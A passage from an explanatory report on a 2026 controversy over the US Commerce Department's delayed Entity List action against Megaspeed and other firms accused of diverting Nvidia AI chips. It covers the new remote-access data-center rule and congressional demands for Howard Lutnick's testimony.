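But the defense is hard to reconcile with the three approvals that Axios reported. If Trump had ordered a crackdown three times, he would probably know whether his commerce secretary had held it up, and would object to the delay. He may not have given orders as definite as the Axios sources believed, or he may have decided later to protect a man he has known for three decades. His "might" is too vague to show which explanation is more likely.

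He repeated his confidence in Lutnick on 20 November, the day Bessent told CNBC that everyone was committed to the president's instructions. The White House still expressed "complete confidence" in Lutnick on 7 December. Its statements praised him as "the most transformative Commerce Secretary in modern history" and as a champion of Trump's trade and tariff policies. That praise did not address how he handled export controls. CNN reported on 5 December that Trump appeared to be sticking by Lutnick "for now", while Lutnick had "increasingly few allies within his own party" (Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick Prepares for Pivotal Nvidia Hearing* (2026)).

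Trump had a financial interest in Nvidia's recovery, so he was not an impartial judge of anyone in the affair. He had held a stake in the company worth more than $60 million before the scandal broke, according to Talking Points Memo, which linked to a Washington Post report. He also had political reasons to want the affair over.

### Lutnick's ties to Nvidia

Lutnick's critics blamed the delay on his being too close to Nvidia. The Journal's sources referred to his "longstanding relationship" with Jensen Huang. On 12 November the New York Times reported that people in the administration and Congress accused Commerce of becoming "too cozy" with the company and its co-founder, according to Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick Took Softer Line On Nvidia* (2026). These descriptions come mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom wanted Lutnick gone, and don't specify anything that either man did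 for the other.

Lutnick's agreement with Jensen Huang on policy is much better documented. In July 2025 Lutnick said publicly that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", while the United States kept its best chips at home. Huang had been making nearly the same case to Trump, and Curi and Caputo credit him with largely convincing both Trump and Lutnick. This was successful lobbying, and an official can accept a company's argument because he finds it persuasive.

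The Times also reported a case in which Lutnick's position helped Nvidia. Trump administration officials had approached Oracle, the American software and cloud company, about canceling a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent. Kessler objected that Lutnick had problems with canceling it because that would stop the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Lutnick reportedly said he didn't understand the rush to scrap the deal.

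Kessler reportedly objected to Nvidia's shipments, which makes this episode more damaging than general talk of friendship. But canceling would have cost Oracle $7 billion in business too, and leasing chips to a Chinese company was generally legal at the time. A commerce secretary who cared only about American exports, or only about the truce with Beijing, could have taken the same position, so the episode doesn't establish Lutnick's motive.

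### The family brokerage

In November, the Times reported that the Lutnick family's brokerage was "involved" in Southeast Asia's computing business, according to a headline that 黃 lists among related stories. The headline doesn't mention Megaspeed or any decision by Lutnick.

Even this limited link raises a possible conflict of interest because the business was in Southeast Asia, where critics said Commerce had hindered a crackdown on chip shipments. Data centers there depend on the chips that BIS controls. If the brokerage earned fees from financing or trading connected with those data centers, looser controls could have increased the income of Lutnick's family. Officials are supposed to avoid such situations even if they would have made the same decisions.

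Showing that the family's business influenced the Megaspeed decision would take much more evidence. An investigator would need to know what the brokerage did and for which clients, whether it stood to earn anything further when Commerce was considering the restrictions, whether Lutnick knew, and whether he had kept a financial interest or recused himself. A fee for a finished transaction would give him little reason to delay a listing a year later, but a stake in a data center that had not yet received its chips would give him a strong one.

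Commerce's treatment of other companies is a partial check on whether private interests drove its decisions. The listings it had reportedly held back included that of ChangXin Memory Technologies, which Senator Cotton was urging Lutnick in November to shut out of the American market. Sparing ChangXin had no obvious benefit for Nvidia or for data centers in Southeast Asia, so the trade truce explains that decision better than any private interest does. The truce could also explain the delay over Megaspeed. It is a weaker explanation for the Oracle deal if Kessler did object in order to protect Nvidia's shipments.

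## The blacklisting of Megaspeed and the rule on overseas data centers

Commerce moved against Megaspeed just as Bessent was blaming the department for not doing so. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force a rule on overseas data centers, which restricts how much computing power from advanced American chips an operator anywhere in the world can supply to Chinese companies. On 23 November, the day after Bessent's *Face the Nation* interview, BIS filed the rule that put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The listing restricts what seven named companies can buy.

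### Renting chips abroad

Until November, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could pay a data center in Malaysia to let its engineers in China use them over the internet. BIS had long allowed this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces the policy to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

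A Chinese company therefore needed a license to own H100s in Malaysia but could rent the same chips from a Singapore-owned operator there. The January 2026 rule on sales to China required a Chinese cloud company that bought H200s under license to screen its remote users, but the operator in Malaysia could rent out faster Blackwell chips to Chinese customers without telling BIS who they were.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to ship advanced chips to any data center if the seller knows the center will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries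 include China. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, the measure of chip speed that BIS also used in January. An H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which counts as about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or about 330 of the faster B200s. That is a small cluster by the standards of the leading AI developers. Megaspeed's $804 million order for GB300 systems would have exceeded the threshold many times over if Chinese customers had rented the chips.

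An operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work between connected buildings, because BIS counts data centers that share work and data as one. Unconnected sites apparently count separately. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H100s from each of several operators without triggering the rule, although training one large model across those sites would be difficult.

The requirement also applies after delivery. If a data center in Malaysia opens with local customers and later signs a large Chinese customer, its operator then needs a license, even if someone else bought the chips. A supplier also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

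The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. BIS wrote that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could benefit companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and it may be hard to police, since chips that rank videos can also train AI models.

Operators already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users "significant but contestable". These claims matter for Megaspeed because renting to Chinese customers is the innocent explanation for much of what made the company look suspicious. An operator could defend such rentals by citing the 2009 and 2014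 opinions.

Sellers need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the seller reports the shipment. BIS wrote that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing under the export rules. It also formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, whose unenforced worldwide license requirement had stayed in the regulations for a year and a half.

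### Who wrote the data-center rule

Two days after Bessent told CNBC that "Commerce has the pen", BIS announced a rule that it attributed to someone else's pen. In the announcement, dated 15 November, BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with both ordering the rule and writing it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

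Agencies rarely name another department as the author of their own rules. Commerce may have done so to give credit, to answer Bessent, or to distance itself from a measure that would annoy Nvidia and Beijing. The announcement shows that another department can write an export rule, which weakens Bessent's remark if it is taken literally. It doesn't refute his complaint, because the rule had no force until BIS issued it.

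BIS announced the rule ten days after the Oval Office meeting at which Trump reportedly said, "Let's get it done." Much of the text was probably ready before the meeting, since officials are unlikely to have written such a technical rule from scratch in ten days, and Wiley called it "long-awaited". It isn't clear which department had been holding it.

### The seven companies

BIS filed the Entity List rule, Federal Register document 2026-23999, at 4:15 p.m. Washington time on 23 November, and it took effect that day. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account of its contents in *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). The details below combine the entries with other sources' reports about ownership.

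| Listed under | Company | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | The parent company; its aliases include 7Road International |
| Singapore | Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | A subsidiary of Alibaba |
| Singapore | Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Three Singapore addresses, no alias |
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Wholly owned by Megaspeed International |
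| Malaysia | PT Megaspeed International | Same three addresses as Speedmatrix, one of them unit B0342 of a commercial complex in Johor |
| Malaysia | MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Has an address at unit B0341 of the same complex |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Shares the 7Road International alias |

A seller now needs a license to supply any of the seven with anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial. The requirement covers exports from the United States, reexports from other countries and transfers within one country. Goods already on their way on 23 November could continue under the old terms if they arrived by 23 December.

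The listing changed less for advanced chips than it seems to, because the data-center rule had already made sellers apply for a license to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand four days earlier. The listing replaced case-by-case review of those applications with a presumption of denial and extended the license requirement to ordinary goods. Apex was already under tighter rules. Its parent is Chinese, so the headquarters test had covered it since November 2023.

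BIS listed the seven companies because of a "significant risk" that they were diverting, or would divert, advanced computing goods to unauthorized users or uses, according to the rule as quoted by Bot Mutiny. BIS did not find that any of them had diverted a chip, and it did not describe any shipment, customer or site or explain how the companies were connected. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes the six companies other than Apex as affiliated with Megaspeed. MSFusion's neighboring address supports this, but nothing in the Swiftdata entry does.

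Alibaba called the listing of its subsidiary Apex a mistake and said it would take legal action. It said Apex had never diverted restricted chips to an unauthorized destination. Company records that Reuters reviewed show that an Alibaba unit deposited $3.6 billion with Megaspeed. If Apex was that unit, the payments would help explain why BIS listed Apex alongside Megaspeed, but a deposit for computing power isn't evidence of diversion.

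Megaspeed said it operated lawfully and complied with American export controls, according to *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news portal 蕃新聞. Earlier in the month, the company had said that no verifiable evidence supported the press reports about it. CNBC's story on the listing included no comment from Megaspeed.

Malaysia objected to the entry for PT Megaspeed. Its trade ministry reportedly said it recognized only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian companies and had no record of PT Megaspeed running or renting space in a Malaysian data center. "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, so BIS may have listed an Indonesian firm under Malaysia because the firm had an address there.

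### Why November

Commerce gave no public reason for acting when it did. BIS had not posted a press release on the listing by the morning of 25 November, Japan time, about a day after filing the rule. The risk it cited was not new, since its investigators had opened the case in 2024 and most of the public grounds for suspicion dated from October 2025. Commerce may have had new evidence that it did not publish.

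The change from its earlier practice was abrupt. 日本時事新聞 checked the titles of the 14 BIS rules published in 2026 and found only two others on the Entity List, both from August. One removed a Turkish company and the other two addresses of a Hong Kong company. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the seven companies were the first additions since October 2025.

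Trump had defended the delay as diplomatically necessary on 16 November, when he was about to leave for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. Fear of offending China could explain waiting until after the trip, especially since the list included a subsidiary of Alibaba, but it can't easily explain why BIS announced the data-center rule first, the day before he left, and put it into force three days after. That rule gave Beijing more to object to than the blacklisting of a Singapore company, because it affects every Chinese company that rents advanced chips abroad on a large scale.

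Domestic pressure fits the dates better. Trump had reportedly approved a crackdown on 5 November, Bessent had criticized Commerce on television on 13 and 22 November, and Congress was asking questions. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on the day of the listing, but no public evidence connects the two decisions.

### What an earlier listing would have changed

Bessent's complaint assumes that the months without a listing did some harm. How much depends first on whether anyone was still supplying Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice Departments say that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, while Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, dated his order to October. If Nvidia followed its own decision, a listing in the spring of 2026 would not have stopped any direct sales. A listing in July 2025, just after the end-use check, could have stopped some if Teter's date is right.

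Sales through other suppliers are the strongest reason to think that blacklisting Megaspeed earlier would have helped. Nvidia's decision did not bind other suppliers, and Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about it. On 24 November 2026, Faisal reported that the directory on Nvidia's website still included Megaspeed as an official cloud partner. A server maker that relied on the directory would have had no reason to turn Megaspeed away.

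The Entity List is public and binds all suppliers of goods subject to American export controls, including foreign ones. Large exporters routinely check their customers against it. The server makers would therefore have learned of a listing whether or not Nvidia warned them, though it would have made little difference to any supplier BIS had already told privately to stop.

Whether Megaspeed received much hardware this way after June 2025 is less certain. Its order from the Inspur-linked supplier is documented, but the delivery is inferred. Servers with the GB300 chip first reached customers in July 2025, so any deliveries under that order almost certainly came after the date the two departments give for Nvidia's cutoff. A supplier willing to break American law might also have ignored a listing, though it would still have needed a source of chips.

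If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, the headquarters test already required a license for these sales. But to apply that test, a seller had to know who owned a shell company. With a listing, a seller only had to look up the customer's name, and could no longer use the customer's unclear ownership as an excuse for shipping without a license.

The effect of an earlier listing would have depended largely on how many companies BIS named. If BIS had listed Megaspeed International during the six weeks when the affiliates rule was in force, the restrictions would automatically have covered its wholly owned subsidiary, Speedmatrix. After the rule was suspended on 10 November 2025, listing only the parent would have left Speedmatrix free to buy in its own name, provided the parent took no part in the purchase. The affiliates rule might never have covered MSFusion or Swiftdata, whose owners are not publicly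 known. BIS avoided this problem in November 2026 by naming all seven companies, which it could have done earlier.

A listing would also have made it harder to keep existing servers running. Large AI clusters need a steady supply of replacement parts, and the license requirement covers parts, software and technical data as well as chips. Suppliers would have had to stop sending controlled parts. Megaspeed could still have downloaded software that Nvidia publishes freely, since published software is generally outside the EAR. These effects are inferred from the rules, and public accounts don't show whether anyone was servicing Megaspeed's machines in 2025 or 2026.

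A listing would have had little direct effect on the chips Megaspeed already had. It does not require a company to return chips or switch them off. Sending the chips on to China already required a license, so a listing would not have changed the legality of diversion. It also would not have stopped Megaspeed from renting the chips to Chinese customers, which only the data-center rule made subject to a license. Bessent had good reason to say that the rule "may be more important" than the listing.

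The indirect effects may be larger. On 24 November, Malaysia's trade ministry said the country's investment agency would advise every data-center operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). Speedmatrix brought its own servers and chips into Malaysia as a tenant, so this advice could deprive it of the building and power it needs to use them, which American export law could not have done by itself.

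Malaysia issued its advice within a day of the listing, and an earlier listing would plausibly have brought the advice sooner. Earlier advice might have interrupted Megaspeed's business while investigators were still trying to locate its chips. It could also have caused more chips to be moved, because a tenant that loses its space has to take its servers elsewhere. 蕃新聞 reports that Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country. Smugglers would ignore that requirement.

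Nobody has published Megaspeed's deliveries by date, so it is not known how many chips an earlier blacklisting would have kept from the company. If most of the chips arrived in 2024 and the first half of 2025, even a listing right after the end-use check would have come too late to stop them. But if server makers were still delivering in 2026, each month of delay let more hardware through.

A licensing rule for Malaysia would have cut off new chips more reliably than a listing, since it would have applied to every seller and to any buyer that wasn't American-owned. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced plans to require additional licenses for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, citing known cases of diversion, according to 日本時事新聞. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that same month. The license requirement took effect eighteen months later, in November 2026.

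## The Senate's demand for sworn testimony, from 12 November 2026

The Senate Banking Committee asked Lutnick to testify about his department's oversight of Nvidia's exports before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November. He agreed, backed out, offered to speak in private and then accepted a public hearing scheduled for 17 December. As of 8 December, he had not answered the main accusations under oath. His department had denied the Situation Room confrontation through a spokesperson, and most of his accusers were anonymous.

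### Why the Banking Committee oversees export controls

Rule XXV of the *Standing Rules of the Senate*, which Budget Counsel's *Rule 25 Standing Committees* reproduces, sends all proposed legislation on export controls to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. The House gives the subject to its Foreign Affairs Committee, whose chairman, Brian Mast, published the chip license records in November.

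Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, relied on the Standing Rules and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 when he wrote to Jensen Huang, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony*. BIS gets its authority from the same act, so the committee that oversees the act can ask why BIS did or did not put a company on the Entity List.

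Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had been asking for testimony for almost a year. On 11 December 2025, three days after Trump announced the H200 sales, she called for Lutnick and Jensen Huang to testify about them (Alper, 2025, *Democratic Senator calls on Nvidia CEO to testify*). In June 2026, a letter to Scott published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) complained that a hearing on AI that week would lack key witnesses and asked to hear directly from Trump administration officials.

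In July, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) announced that Warren was using a legal power to demand information from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about the enforcement of chip controls. Six days later, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she told Lutnick and Kessler that BIS was reportedly no longer issuing licenses on time and that it had "failed to meaningfully update the Entity List", a passage quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration* (2026). Lutnick had this written complaint about the lack of new listings more than three months before the Nvidia scandal. Warren was in the minority and could not call witnesses on her own, but in November the Republican chairman also wanted to hear from Lutnick.

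### Scott's letters of 12 November

Scott wrote to Lutnick and Jensen Huang on 12 November, the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, and asked both men to testify in public. He warned Huang that the committee was "prepared to use all tools at our disposal, including subpoenas". *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify* (Pringle, 2026) reported that the warning applied to both men and that both were to appear on 3 December. It also reproduces a post from the committee's Republicans that gives 3 December for Huang but 10 December for Lutnick.

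Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer said on 13 November that "Secretary Lutnick has proactively agreed to appear voluntarily," according to ABC News' *House and Senate Republicans call on Howard Lutnick, Jensen Huang to testify* (2026). But the chairman had just asked him to appear. A US official confirmed the date of 10 December to CBS News, according to its report *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*.

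Warren, a member of the committee, told reporters that Lutnick and Kessler "must explain why they have not closed export control loopholes". BIS closed a large loophole on 19 November, a week after Scott's letters, when its rule on overseas data centers took effect.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Fox News on 12 November that he believed Lutnick had "defied President Trump's directive" not to sell high-end chips to China. Trump had publicly approved sales of the H200, which weakens both this accusation and the one Bessent made on CNBC the next morning. Banks would have a better case if he meant Blackwell chips, which Trump had not approved for China.

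### Kennedy's two possibilities

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the committee, did the most to turn the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick into a demand for testimony. He told CNN on 12 November that he wasn't naive about affairs, but that a man having one should make sure it was not with a Chinese spy, adding, "I mean, check their LinkedIn page for God's sake."

On NBC's *Meet the Press* on 22 November, Kennedy said he was less interested in Jensen Huang than in Lutnick and Bessent. He wanted to bring both secretaries before a committee, "put them under oath" and ask them "not to stab each other", Mollman reported.

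Kennedy said that either Commerce had let the Chinese Communist Party get around the controls on advanced chips "or they didn't know what they were doing". He then ruled out incompetence and said it appeared that officials had "knowingly allowed this to happen". He stressed the word "appears" and, as Mollman pointed out, gave no specific evidence that Commerce had knowingly permitted a violation.

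By 1 December he was more careful. He told reporters there was "an appearance, I emphasize an appearance" that Commerce was not enforcing the controls, a lesser charge than knowingly helping China evade them, and said, "I'm not making any accusations." Hanson (2026), in *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*, noted that he had still presented no specific evidence.

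Kennedy's choice between complicity and incompetence leaves out another possibility. Commerce officials could have known that investigators suspected Megaspeed, but not that it had diverted any chips, and delayed listing it to protect the trade truce. On 16 November, Trump had given much the same reason for the delay. Chinese companies also got some of their computing power legally, by buying H200s under license and renting chips abroad.

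If a senator puts Kennedy's question to Lutnick in those words, Lutnick may be able to answer truthfully that he never knowingly let China get around the controls, which would not explain the delay. He would find it harder to avoid questions about when he first heard of the suspicions, who asked him to act on them and what he did next.

### No formal request to Bessent

Kennedy had suggested calling both secretaries, but Scott sent his letters of 12 November to Lutnick and Jensen Huang. No formal request to Bessent had been reported by 8 December. Inviting him would not have been unusual, because Treasury secretaries regularly testify before the Banking Committee.

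Without Bessent, the committee will hear only one side of the dispute under oath. He made his accusations in television interviews, where nobody asked him whether the Treasury had filed a proposal with the End-User Review Committee, which decides who goes on the Entity List. Lutnick can say whether Commerce received one, but if he says it didn't, senators will need Bessent or the Treasury's files to find out whether the Treasury ever wrote one.

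### The withdrawal and the new date

On 1 December, Kennedy told reporters at the Capitol that Lutnick was "no longer willing to appear". Kennedy, who had learned of this about an hour earlier, called it "a huge mistake".

Scott confirmed the refusal on X later that day and called it "troubling and potentially telling". He demanded that Commerce retain all its documents and communications about Nvidia and Megaspeed, and said he would summon Kessler to testify, according to Bragg's *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony* (2026). He still expected Lutnick to appear and was "prepared to compel him to do so". The demand also covered Super Micro Computer, the server maker that Singapore's police wanted records from, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

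*GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, says the hearing Lutnick had agreed to attend was "last week". That must be a mistake, because Scott complained in his statement of a refusal to appear "next week", which fits 10 December.

Calling Lutnick's withdrawal "potentially telling" overstates what it shows. His reason is unknown, since Commerce did not immediately respond when Axios asked about it. An official whose department is helping with an open criminal investigation might have a legitimate reason to withdraw. But two weeks earlier, Lutnick's spokesperson had said publicly that he was willing to testify, and the criminal investigation was already publicly known.

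Kessler could be the more useful witness. He reportedly attended the deputies' meetings on Megaspeed, and he dealt with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. He would know which warnings he passed on to Lutnick and what instructions he got back.

Lutnick's refusal lasted less than a day. Late on 1 December, a White House official told Politico that Lutnick would accept a new date, although Commerce had not commented. On 2 December the Washington Post reported that he would testify "in private rather than in public", as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick Will Testify to Senators in Private Hearing* (2026). Bloomberg described the session as an interview on 17 December.

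By the end of that Wednesday, Lutnick had agreed to a public hearing on the same date. Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, reported that getting his agreement took repeated negotiations with Scott, threats of a subpoena and White House involvement. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced the agreement the next day in a two-sentence statement saying that Lutnick had agreed to testify "voluntarily" and had "committed to answering the Committee's questions".

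The committee could hold a public session first and then deal with sensitive subjects in a closed one. Rubio's memo about Jensen Huang is highly classified, and prosecutors may not want a witness to describe the Megaspeed investigation on television. But most of the questions about the delay, such as whether anyone proposed a listing and when, don't depend on secret intelligence. Bessent had also made his case in public, and voters would have learned of a private answer from Lutnick only through leaks.

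The Commerce statement does not mention an oath, but Lutnick will probably have to take one, since Jensen Huang did before the same committee on 3 December. Knowingly making a false statement to a congressional investigation can be a crime even without an oath, so taking one would add more to the seriousness of the occasion than to Lutnick's legal risk.

### The conditional subpoena of 3 December

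Kennedy promised to vote for a subpoena, but his vote alone was not enough to issue one. Hanson explains that under the Banking Committee's rules, the chairman can subpoena a witness if the ranking member agrees, or the committee can do so by majority vote. Warren, the ranking member, had wanted Lutnick's testimony for a year, so Scott, the chairman, could almost certainly have issued a subpoena with her agreement instead of holding a vote.

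During Jensen Huang's hearing on 3 December, Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, moved to authorize a subpoena, pointing out that Lutnick had already rescheduled once. The committee approved the motion by voice vote, with no audible opposition. Voice votes are not recorded by name, so none of the committee's 13 Republicans had to go on record against a cabinet secretary whom Trump was still defending.

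The motion lets Scott subpoena Lutnick without going back to the committee if Lutnick fails to appear on 17 December. Headlines such as CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* are accurate but easy to misread, because the committee has not subpoenaed him.

The vote mainly saves time. If Lutnick canceled on the morning of the hearing, Scott could sign a subpoena that day. Without the vote, he would first have to get Warren's agreement or assemble a majority in the week before Christmas.

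A subpoena to a cabinet secretary is hard to enforce. If Lutnick defied one, the Senate could vote to hold him in contempt and ask for his prosecution, but the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, would decide whether to bring the case. Lawsuits over such subpoenas can take years. The threat worked on 2 December probably more because a public fight with a Republican chairman would have been embarrassing than because Lutnick feared a court.

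As Lotz and Pantazi describe it, the motion also covers only a failure to appear. Lutnick could appear and still decline to answer some questions. He might cite the criminal investigation of Megaspeed, the classification of the memo or the confidentiality of his conversations with the president. A refusal to discuss those conversations would hurt the committee most, since the dispute over Trump's reported approvals in May and August depends on what he and Lutnick said to each other in private.

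### What the hearing with Jensen Huang added about Commerce

The committee called its 3 December hearing "Oversight of U.S. Export Controls", but the only witness was Jensen Huang, according to the notice in the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*. Most of what the hearing produced concerned Nvidia.

In his opening statement, Scott said the committee would find out "who knew what and when they knew it". He complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Much of this was probably still going on, because BIS had restricted the practice only two weeks before the hearing and existing operators had until February to comply.

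Warren thanked Scott for holding the hearing in public. She said one of her main questions was how Jensen Huang had spent years putting national security at risk for profit "and why our government let him do that". Huang could not answer the second part, which is a reason to want Lutnick to testify as well.

According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang told Scott he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. This is a strong admission that the export controls are being evaded, because Huang heads the company that makes the chips. It does not show that any of the chips went through Megaspeed or that Commerce knew of any particular shipment.

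Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said Teter had told House investigators a day earlier that Commerce had given him direct access to shape export control rules before it issued them. According to Kim, Teter also said he had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

This was Kim's summary of another man's closed-door testimony. Agencies often ask companies whether a technical rule will work, and BIS has good reason to consult someone first because it can issue chip rules without public comment. But a draft that reaches the Chinese companies it is meant to restrict gives them time to stock up on chips or rearrange their contracts. Whether Commerce is to blame for that depends on whether it knew, or should have guessed, that Nvidia would pass the drafts on. Senators can ask Lutnick which drafts Nvidia saw, who sent them and on what conditions.

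### The House and the Democratic inquiries

The House Republicans started with Nvidia. On 12 November, Mast, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Rick Crawford of the Intelligence Committee asked Jensen Huang to come to a closed-door interview on 1 December and Teter to one on 2 December. They gave both men until 8 p.m. on 13 November to confirm in writing or face a subpoena. Both testified, Huang for more than 11 hours.

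In their letter to Teter, the chairmen said they wanted to ask about reports of Nvidia's "interference in U.S. export control policies and investigations, including those involving Megaspeed". They interviewed only the company's side, although any interference would also have involved government officials. Teter could describe his conversation with Kessler, but not what BIS did afterward. Mast later told Axios that lawmakers also had questions for Kessler. Stephen Wilcox, the former BIS official, told Mollman that subpoenas for Kessler and other senior Commerce officials could help establish who had decided not to blacklist Megaspeed sooner.

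Representatives Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, both Democrats, wrote to Lutnick on 19 November to ask about the reported pause in the investigation. They also asked whether anyone at Commerce had raised concerns about Kessler's involvement in the case and whether Lutnick had communicated with Nvidia about Megaspeed.

That last question addresses the charge of favoritism more directly than anything the senators asked in public. The charge would be much more serious if Lutnick and Jensen Huang had discussed Megaspeed while BIS was investigating it, and considerably weaker if they had not.

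On 12 November the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee and the House Ways and Means Committee opened a broader inquiry into the administration's recent dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Those committees handle taxes and trade, so the inquiry could extend to the government's 25 percent share of the H200 sales.

In 2026 these Democrats could ask questions and publish letters, but they needed Republican support to compel answers. That changes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, which they won in the November elections. The majority party chairs the committees and schedules their hearings. Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, would normally succeed Scott as chair.

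Lutnick therefore had little to gain from delaying his testimony. If he had refused until January, he would have faced a Democratic chairman who had already accused him of bringing BIS nearly to a halt. The hearing on 17 December at least gives him a first chance to explain himself while his fellow Republicans run the committee.

### Threats to Commerce's money and powers

By early December, some lawmakers were discussing penalties before they had heard Lutnick's answers. On *Meet the Press* on 6 December, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, accused him of ignoring warning signs about Megaspeed and said he was prepared to withhold money from the Commerce Department. Van Hollen is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that oversees Commerce's funding, which makes his threat credible. But a spending bill also needs House approval and Trump's signature, and a broad cut could leave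 BIS with less money for end-use checks and investigators. A senator who thinks Commerce enforced the rules too weakly should want more of both. A cut limited to the secretary's own office would avoid that problem.

Other lawmakers have suggested taking away Lutnick's authority over export controls or removing him from office, Mollman reported. Congress could move the authority to another department by law, though Trump could veto the bill. A transfer follows from Bessent's complaint that Commerce "has the pen", but it would not have guaranteed an earlier listing. If fear of upsetting China caused the delay, another department would have faced the same pressure from Trump. Removing Lutnick against Trump's wishes would require impeachment by the House and a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which Democrats could not reach without many Republicans.

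Some Republicans sounded nearly as critical. Tom Cotton, who had asked Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed in October 2025, told CBS's *60 Minutes* on 6 December that something had gone "badly wrong" inside the Commerce Department. He asked why it had taken a public scandal about Jensen Huang to get Megaspeed blacklisted, and said Congress needed to find out "who it was, why it was, how it happened". He did not name Lutnick in those remarks.

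Congress was also considering changes to the controls themselves, some of them in the annual defense bill. A package of amendments to the Senate's version includes a strengthened MATCH Act, which would push allied countries to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved an earlier text 36–8 in April. The act is meant to stop China from making its own advanced chips and would not have affected Megaspeed, which was buying finished ones. The Chip Security Act, which the same committee approved 42–0 in March, is much more relevant to the case. It would require technology to verify the location of advanced AI chips, so an inspector looking for Megaspeed's hardware would not have to rely on the company's paperwork. Its lead sponsors, Cotton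 and Representative Bill Huizenga, had asked Lutnick on 20 March to start applying some of its protections against diversion without waiting for Congress, according to *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026), from Cotton's office.

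## Public Citizen's December 2026 timeline and the charge of delay

On 1 December 2026, the day Lutnick backed out of testifying, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen published a timeline titled *How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Mishandled the Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. The press release announcing it was titled *How Howard Lutnick’s Commerce Department Handled The Nvidia Scandal* (2026), which uses "Handled" instead of "Mishandled" and doesn't mention smuggling.

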